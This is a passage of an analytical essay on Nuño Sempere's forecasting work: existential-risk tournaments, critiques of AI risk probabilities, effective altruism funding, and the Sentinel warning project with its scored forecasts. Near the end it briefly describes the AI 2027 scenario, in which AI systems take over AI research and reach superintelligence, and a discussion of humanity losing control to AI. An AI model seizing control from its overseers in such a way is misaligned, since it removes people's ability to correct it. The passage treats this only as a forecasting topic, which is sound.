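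It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. The tournament had many more people and gave them an incentive to be accurate, while Samotsvety's members had probably spent longer on the subject. Neither sample was neutral. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and one commenter suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Question wording can also change the estimates. In a separate public survey, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters.

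The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance.

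This fits Sempere's fear that good short-term forecasters learn to expect too little change. But the same people expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so it is not a general rule. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that, like his "predict no change" example, assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

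In his essay, Sempere had suggested, as a "Faustian bargain", asking short-term and long-term questions together and giving more weight on the long-term ones to the forecasters who did best on the short-term ones. In the tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so this weighting would have done little to settle the disagreement over AI, at least on the 38 questions available so far.

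The institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave took place in May and June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe on the same scale, with more than 10% of people dead within five years:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
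|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even under the slow scenario, the estimate is about the same as the one superforecasters gave in 2022 without assuming any scenario. The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. Forecasters may get some of the feedback that Sempere found missing from questions like this.

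### Too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew a harsher conclusion from the same tournament. They argued that a forecaster can defend a number to a skeptic with past cases, a theory or a track record. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. AI has no comparable set of past cases and no such theory. The tournament's forecasts also varied widely, with a quarter of the AI experts putting extinction at 12% or more and a quarter of the superforecasters putting it at practically zero.

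Narayanan and Kapoor used a thought experiment to examine forecasters' track records. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them exactly. The other never reports less than a floor ε of 1%, and so overstates every risk below 1%, some by orders of magnitude. The two differ on only a fraction ε of events, and by little on each, so their average Brier scores differ by roughly ε³. Chance variation in the scores is far larger, so the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart grows as 1/ε⁶, or about a trillion for a 1% floor. Telling them apart with the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, takes about a hundred million.

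Sempere's 2% example illustrates his worry that scores make forecasters who ignore rare disasters look better than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor worried that scores cannot identify forecasters who exaggerate the risk of such disasters. Because of both problems, past scores can't establish the reliability of Samotsvety's 25% estimate or the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate.

Sempere nevertheless judged that forecasting "does OK" compared with the alternatives. Effective altruists had also relied on books about superintelligence in the abstract, Open Philanthropy's models, forum debates and deference to prominent intellectuals. None of these seemed great to him, and the ones closest to punditry seemed worse than forecasting.

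The two verdicts conflict less than they appear to because they address different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether a government could justify burdensome restrictions to the people subject to them. They had no objection to companies or other private decision-makers using such forecasts, and they wanted more forecasting of AI milestones and economic effects. Sempere asked what to use when one has to form a view anyway. A rough estimate with a published range can be good enough for that purpose even if it is a poor basis for law.

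Narayanan and Kapoor went too far, however, when they added that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. As a reader pointed out, if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in that claim either. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a note that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. This is a reasonable principle for a liberal state, but it is not evidence that the danger is small.

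### One funder and a few judges

Narayanan and Kapoor also said that the forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism and may share its worries. By then Sempere had fallen out with much of the movement's leadership. In *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism* (2024), he told newcomers what he wished they knew before joining, and advised them to "walk away more often".

Sempere began with funding. He estimated that Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, directed about 90% of effective altruism's money. The evidence for this figure is thin. Open Philanthropy gave $450 million in 2021, and Sempere guessed that all other funders together gave at most $45 million, of which he could attribute $23 million to the investor Jaan Tallinn. The exact share could easily be wrong, but his point holds as long as no other funder comes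 close.

Having one dominant funder would matter less if applicants could prove their worth. In global health they roughly can, because an evaluator such as GiveWell estimates what a charity achieves per dollar, and good charities get funded. In AI safety, nobody can reliably show that one agenda is better than another. Sempere wrote that grants in the field rest on the personal judgment of a small circle of overworked leaders who are slow to trust new people. Applicants then compete for access to those leaders, and some visit or move to the San Francisco Bay Area, which puts people who are good at research but bad at socializing at a disadvantage.

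Sempere wrote his two essays separately, but the problems they describe may have a common cause. AI risk forecasts and AI safety grants both concern results that nobody can yet measure, so nothing outside the community corrects mistakes, and people rely more on the opinions of trusted colleagues. If so, the same social judgment helps shape both the probabilities and the funding. The tournament results are consistent with this, since the group with far more ties to effective altruism gave higher estimates and argument changed almost no one's estimate. But they don't prove it, because the experts also predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did, and their higher estimates may owe more to their knowledge than to their social ties.

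Sempere had already evaluated Open Philanthropy's grants in an area where estimates are possible. *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (Sempere, 2022) examined about $200 million in grants made between 2013 and 2021. He estimated that a QALY, a year of life in full health, cost $8,160 through systemic reform of US prisons, $690 through cash transfers to poor households and $245 through protection against malaria. His first figure for prison reform had been $76,000. Commenters pointed out that he had averaged the ratio of cost to benefit instead of dividing average cost by average benefit, and he corrected it within a week.

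The order did not change, but the best prison project he modeled, closing New York's Rikers Island jail, came to $837, almost as good as the cash transfers. He also conceded that his main model left out reoffending and the public money saved on prisons. A program officer at Open Philanthropy had said the organization estimated the work to be about a quarter as valuable as GiveWell's top charities. Sempere estimated, on average, that systemic reform was about a thirtieth as valuable as malaria protection.

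His complaint about timing is stronger because it depends less on the model. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that GiveWell's charities were increasingly hard to beat, and by Sempere's count it then spent another $100 million on criminal justice. It spun the program out in 2021 and gave the same comparison with GiveWell's charities as its reason in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*. It also praised the team for attracting other major donors and said a parting grant of about $50 million would give the team time to find more. That explains the parting grant but not the large multi-year grants that followed the 2019 post.

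The criminal justice program belonged to the global health portfolio, where Sempere thinks estimates help hold people accountable. Those estimates led to the program's end, though two years late. Funders have no comparable figure that could justify dropping a line of AI safety research.

### Metaculus, the Forum and the replies

Sempere also criticized forecasting grants. Open Philanthropy recommended $5.5 million for Metaculus in May 2022 (Good Ventures, *Metaculus*, 2022) and another $3 million in April 2023 (Good Ventures, *Metaculus*, 2023). Sempere argued that this $8.5 million drew talent toward "Metaculus-shaped things" and that many small experiments would have taught more. A month after his essay, Metaculus received another $2.75 million. Good Ventures' *Metaculus* (2024) cites the platform's strong track record and its value for planning around AI and pandemics.

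In February 2026 the funder, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, announced in *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. Sempere had wanted different forecasting grants rather than fewer, so the decision does not vindicate him. Some critics would cut forecasting funding much further. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* lists even Squiggle, the programming language Sempere had used to calculate his prison estimates, as questionable spending.

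Sempere saw no way for anyone to tell Open Philanthropy that it was making a mistake, except by posting on the Effective Altruism Forum and hoping, or by ambushing someone at a party. He had disagreed with it about forecasting strategy, among other things, and hadn't felt "particularly heard". The prison review is a partial counterexample, since Open Philanthropy's staff read it before publication and told him which of his explanations for the grants seemed right to them.

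Sempere thought the Forum had become slower, more censorious and too expensive, at $2 million a year with six to eight staff. When he linked to his essays there in March 2024, the most detailed reply was about the cost. It came from Habryka, who works on the similar site LessWrong. He said that active users had grown about eightfold, and that $500 per monthly user was reasonable when Facebook earned about $200 a year from each American user. Counting readers who never log in, he put the cost at $50 to $100 each. Others objected that Facebook's revenue is a poor guide to what a forum should cost, and that logged-in users made up around half of the traffic, far more than Habryka had assumed. He revised his estimate of their share to 40%, which implies a cost of about $200 per reader. One commenter raised the more useful question of what the second million dollars buys that the first did not,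 but nobody in the thread had figures for that.

One participant claimed that no self-interested person would criticize the Forum's budget, for fear of its moderators. Another replied that he had read this criticism on the Forum many times. People could evidently complain in public, but Sempere also wanted the leadership to listen.

The sharpest criticism concerned tone. A commenter called JWS objected to what Sempere's own footnote called "bellicose framings", and to his treating effective altruism as a set of institutions rather than mainly a set of ideas. After another commenter defended Sempere and said JWS had misread him, JWS apologized and rewrote much of the comment. Sempere had written that he disagreed with the Forum's "approach to life", and he replaced this with a list of specific complaints. He kept his main point, that people come to effective altruism for the ideas and end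 up optimizing for Open Philanthropy's money, and JWS largely agreed with it.

Sempere had accused leaders of hypocrisy for warning ordinary members about the "unilateralist's curse" while Open Philanthropy made bold bets of its own, such as a $30 million grant to OpenAI. The curse arises when many people could each take a risky step, because the one who acts is likely to be the one who has overestimated its value. Eric Neyman argued that it did not apply to Moskovitz, who was almost the only person able and inclined to make that grant. This answers the charge of hypocrisy but does not address Sempere's broader worry, since a funder with no peers also has nobody in a position to stop a mistake.

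Neither Open Philanthropy nor the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the Forum, replied officially in the thread. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy who sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, did write to Sempere privately. An earlier version of the essay had hinted that the board seat came from Moskovitz's investment in the company. Muehlhauser said it had not, and Sempere struck out the passage and explained why in a note.

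Sempere did not expect the institutions to change. He advised people to take the movement's money at times but stay able to leave comfortably, and to gain influence by building something independent. His own next project was Sentinel.

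## Sentinel and short-range warning of catastrophes, 2024 to 2026

Nuño Sempere's doubts about forecasting AI were one of his reasons for starting Sentinel. He was confident that AI would eventually be a big deal but unsure what form the danger would take. In his history of the project, he reasoned that people may be able to see a threat coming weeks or months ahead even if they couldn't picture it years earlier. He and Misha Yagudin had seen the invasion of Ukraine coming, but they'd had no good way to use the warning to help people.

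Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech had proposed an emergency team called ALERT, inspired by a group that made forecasts during the COVID pandemic. They wanted a prestigious, well-funded organization, but it never formed. Sempere revived the idea in a smaller, cheaper form, with money from three individual donors and his own consultancy.

The approach works only if there are public signs of a threat in advance, as there often are with wars because armies take weeks to move into position. An AI threat may not be visible in this way, since the most telling signs can be inside a company. For example, a team that reads the news would have missed the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of its research.

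### From news feeds to a weekly brief

Sentinel's software collects news and social media posts, and language models pick out the items that might matter. Forecasters then discuss these, estimate the probabilities of events they could lead to, and publish a weekly brief. Sentinel says it goes through millions of news items a week.

The first version of the software searched the news for keywords and emailed the forecasters whatever a language model flagged as urgent, which overwhelmed them at first. By late 2025 it also scanned posts on Twitter and Reddit. A cheap model filtered the posts, and a more expensive one checked what was left. Scanning one Reddit community superficially cost about 50 cents. The team wanted to follow 100,000 communities, which would cost about $50,000 per scan, but it was spending only around $500 a month on language models.

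Sempere runs Sentinel with Rai Sur, who previously co-founded a financial technology startup. In a *Sentinel* fundraising post, Sur and Sempere (2025) reported spending about $300,000 a year and having $700,000 toward a budget of about $1.6 million. Five part-time forecasters cost roughly $85,000 a year and worked for less than the market rate. The newsletter had grown from 552 to 3,936 subscribers in a year.

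Sempere's role may be changing. In August 2025, he wrote on Bluesky that he would have to "de-emphasize object-level forecasting" and might move into financing growth in developing countries (Sempere, 2025). He still co-led Sentinel that November and was publishing its briefs in April 2026. Part of the change may be within Sentinel, where forecasters were to spend less time on individual questions and more on deciding what the software should look for.

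### The emergency team

Sentinel was also supposed to act on its warnings. Its *Emergency response team* describes nine reservists who would drop their other work in a crisis. Sentinel looked for "capable strays", people without ordinary jobs who could travel at short notice. If the team had existed in February 2022, it might have put people on planes out of Ukraine before the draft began.

Sempere partially convened the team once, during and after Iranian strikes on Israel. The forecasters had anticipated the strikes a week ahead and again the day before. The team took no action, but it learned how to assemble faster.

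By November 2025, lack of money had led Sur and Sempere to put aside emergency response, the part of Sentinel meant to turn warnings into help. They thought the reserve team had been too hard to scale and wanted to replace it with an alert system that volunteers could join by themselves. They also wanted to hire a head of emergency response, run three drills and keep $100,000 ready to spend within a day. Together these would cost $425,000, about a quarter of the full budget, and none of it had funding.

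### What could kill a million people

In October 2024, seven members of his forecasting group, Sempere included, estimated the chance that various causes would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. Samotsvety published the results to help Sentinel decide what to watch. The main rows were:

| Cause | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 18% to 40% |
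| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10% to 30% |
| The unexpected | 21% | 15% to 30% |
| World war | 12% | 5% to 40% |
| AI | 10% | 1% to 40% |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1% to 5% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2% to 2.5% |

The rows overlap. If a country used a biological weapon invented by AI in a world war, the deaths would count under all three headings, and under war as well. The AI row therefore covers much more than AI systems attacking people, and its 10% is unrelated to the 10% Sempere gave for doom in 2023.

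The detailed section on war gives 25%, while the summary gives 23%. The five forecasts listed in the detailed section pool to 25%, but none is as low as 18%, the bottom of the summary's range. Adding an 18% forecast lowers the pooled figure to 23%. The world war figures also differ, with 15% in the detailed section and 12% in the summary, and adding a 5% forecast reconciles them. Most likely, each detailed list is missing one low forecast.

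The forecasters counted four pandemics in the past century that would meet the threshold, or a 4% chance per year, which gives about 34% over ten years (1 − 0.96¹⁰). They went lower, partly because medicine has improved. AI has no similar record of past catastrophes to start from, and the six forecasts for it were 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%. The geometric mean of their odds is 0.108, or a probability of 9.7%, and their plain average is 17.3%.

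The method of combining forecasts barely matters where forecasters agree. A plain average would raise the pandemic figure by only one percentage point, but it would nearly double the AI figure, because two of the six forecasters were almost sure that nothing would happen. If the forecaster who said 1% had said 0.1%, the pooled AI figure would have fallen to 6.8%, while the plain average would have stayed at about 17%. If the forecaster who said 40% had said 80%, the pooled figure would have risen to only 12.7%, and the plain average to 24%.

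The comments don't suggest that the two very low forecasts rest on knowledge the others lacked. One forecaster wavered between 0.2% and 20% and joked about averaging the two geometrically. That gives about 2%, which is one of the listed forecasts. Another gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives and a 20% chance if it doesn't:

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

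That forecaster had a view about when superintelligence would come and how dangerous it would be, while the other had no settled view. Both count in the same way toward the 9.7%, so a reader would learn more from the six separate numbers.

The estimate for "the unexpected" comes from only four forecasts, and no method can make it precise, because the category covers whatever the forecasters failed to list. One forecaster raised the worry about missing hypotheses that Sempere had described in 2023. Still, the estimate supports Sempere's case for general monitoring over preparing for a few named threats. He was also struck by how high the figure for war was and how little attention the people around him paid to it.

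### Scoring the forecasts

Sentinel's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1777 as of November 2025. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who answered every question with 23% or 77% would expect about 0.177. Sur and Sempere point out that it is unclear what to compare the score with, because they don't select questions by difficulty. A team that asks mostly about very unlikely events will score close to zero, while an equally skilled team that asks about close elections will not.

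Individual forecasts are easier to examine. On 23 February 2026, Sentinel gave three probabilities for a US strike on Iran, and the war began five days later. Sempere (2026), in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, published further forecasts in April. Seven of the forecasts from these briefs now have outcomes:

| Forecast | Made | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US strikes Iran by March 8 | Feb 23 | 38% | Yes | 0.38 |
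| US strikes Iran by end of March | Feb 23 | 66% | Yes | 0.12 |
| US strikes Iran by end of June | Feb 23 | 79% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Orbán's party wins in Hungary | Apr 6 | 44% | No | 0.19 |
| Democrats take the Senate | Apr 20 | 41% | Yes | 0.35 |
| US-Iran hostilities ongoing on November 3 | Apr 20 | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| Over a month of free shipping through Hormuz by November 3 | Apr 20 | 55% | No | 0.30 |

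PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) settles the Senate result. The question about hostilities takes a little judgment. Associated Press' *US strikes Iranian targets in the Strait of Hormuz, official says* (2026) reports that US forces struck on the eve of the election and were still blockading Iranian oil, so by any ordinary reading the hostilities were ongoing.

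The Hormuz forecast almost certainly failed. More ships crossed after an interim deal in June, but Stephen's *Hormuz traffic hits post-war high, uncertainty persists* described disputes over tolls and a main channel that was still closed. Sentinel's forecasters had said in advance that passage through an Iranian "toll booth" would not count as free. Hilotin's *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still a chokepoint* reported that tanker traffic was down 90% by late August. In late October, hormuz.now's *Is the Strait of Hormuz Open?* (2026) put visible commercial traffic at about 4% of normal. In mid-November, when oil exports were recovering, Schuler's *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (2026) still put traffic at roughly 65% below its prewar level.

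The three forecasts of 20 April have an average Brier score of 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The three misses were linked, because the prolonged war kept the strait closed and its effect on gasoline prices hurt the Republicans. If the events had been independent, Sentinel's probabilities would have implied a 3.7% chance of this combination. Since they are linked, the implied chance was probably higher, though it cannot exceed the 20% that Sentinel gave to continued hostilities. The forecasters had noted in the brief that Middle East conflicts that last this long tend to drag on, but they gave more weight to Trump's wish to be done with the war.

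The February forecasts did better, with an average of 0.18. All three concern a single event, and US forces were visibly moving toward the region. The contrast fits Sempere's belief that forecasting works best at short range, but one war is weak evidence. The 38% forecast for 8 March was still a useful warning for anyone planning to travel in the Gulf.

The score for a fourth February forecast depends on how its wording is read. The forecasters gave a 78% chance that, if a strike occurred by June, there would on 3 November "have been 30 consecutive days without any US strikes on Iran". The last known strikes before the election-eve attack were in early September, so the answer is yes if any 30-day gap counts, with a squared error of 0.05. If the gap has to run up to 3 November, the answer is no and the error is 0.61.

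### The price of a basis point

Sur and Sempere estimated that a fully funded Sentinel would avert 3.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of existential risk, with a range from 0.4 to 11. To judge whether that is good value, they compared the total risk with the total money available to prevent it. If $20 billion is available against a 10% risk, or 1,000 basis points, a project should cost no more than $20 million per basis point averted.

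On a budget of $1.6 million, the central estimate comes to about $460,000 per basis point, about 44 times better than the threshold. By the same figures, Sentinel would remove 0.35% of all existential risk with 0.008% of the money. That is a bold claim for a newsletter and a few part-time forecasters. The estimate also assumes full funding, so it includes the emergency response that Sentinel had not yet been able to pay for.

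The threshold is rough because it gives the average cost of removing all the risk, as if $20 billion could do that. A donor needs to know what the next million dollars would achieve elsewhere.

The estimate relies on a long chain of reasoning, which is a kind of argument Sempere distrusts. For Sentinel to avert an existential catastrophe, a catastrophe has to be approaching and give visible signs, Sentinel has to notice them sooner than others would, and somebody has to act on the warning and succeed. The published range accounts for uncertainty about each number, but not for the possibility that the model leaves out something important.

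Suppose Sentinel averts 3.5 basis points if the model is right and nothing if it is wrong. Under Sempere's 2023 formula for discounting a model, it would then meet the threshold for anyone who trusts the model at least 2.3%. This makes funding it look safe, but almost any cheap project could pass the same test if someone claimed it had a small effect on a huge risk. An averted catastrophe also leaves little evidence to check later, a problem Sempere had complained about in AI safety grants. He and Sur warned that the estimate might be too optimistic because it was their own, and they invited readers to change the inputs.

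### The disagreement with AI 2027

Sur and Sempere contrasted Sentinel with the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In that scenario, AI systems take over AI research and advance from superhuman programming to superintelligence within months during 2027. Sur and Sempere object that this kind of reasoning "has a poor track record when stacking many conditionals". They think some surprise outside the model is very likely. For example, the public might turn against data centers because of their water use, much as fear stopped nuclear power in Germany, or AI might matter first through autonomous drones instead of language models. They would rather follow the near future broadly than study one narrow scenario in depth.

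The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* responds to newspapers that had treated 2027 as a firm prediction. It says the forecasters were never confident of that year. They considered it roughly the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were later. When the AI 2027 scenario came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, their medians had moved to December 2030 and January 2035.

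This is a good answer to anyone who took the scenario for a forecast, but it only partly answers Sur and Sempere, who doubted that working through one detailed path is the best use of effort. The shifts of roughly 2.5 to 3.5 years within nine months support their view that such models are fragile. But METR's assessment of Anthropic now shows AI speeding up AI research, the mechanism at the center of the scenario, and a reader of *AI 2027* would have known to look for it.

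The two groups are also closer than they appear from the argument. Lifland, who co-founded Samotsvety with Sempere, contributed to the October 2024 table. In April 2026, Sentinel's own forecasters gave a median date of 2031 for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, with a range from 2028 to 2050. They assumed that no catastrophe would intervene and that neither governments nor companies would slow development. The brief first printed 2039, and Sentinel corrected it a week later. Both groups take the possibility of superintelligence in the early 2030s seriously, so they disagree mainly about how to prepare.

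Sentinel's other AI forecasts that month were about nearer events. Anthropic had just restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. On average, the forecasters expected an openly available model of similar ability by 15 December 2026, with a range from May 2026 to May 2028. They gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack or campaign would do more than $15 billion of damage by April 2027. They also gave a 39% chance that at least two senators from each party would cosponsor a bill mentioning extinction risk from AI by January 2029.

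These are group figures, and Sempere's recent remarks on AI are mostly brief. In November 2025 he complained that some people want particular threat models to be right and "bend evidence to fit their notions". In September 2025 he described a conversation about humanity losing control to AI, in which he pointed out that Paraguay does not rule the world and does fine. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that losing power must mean disaster, but Paraguay's neighbors are human societies that gain from trading with it. Even so, a war against three of them in the 1860s killed a large part of its population.
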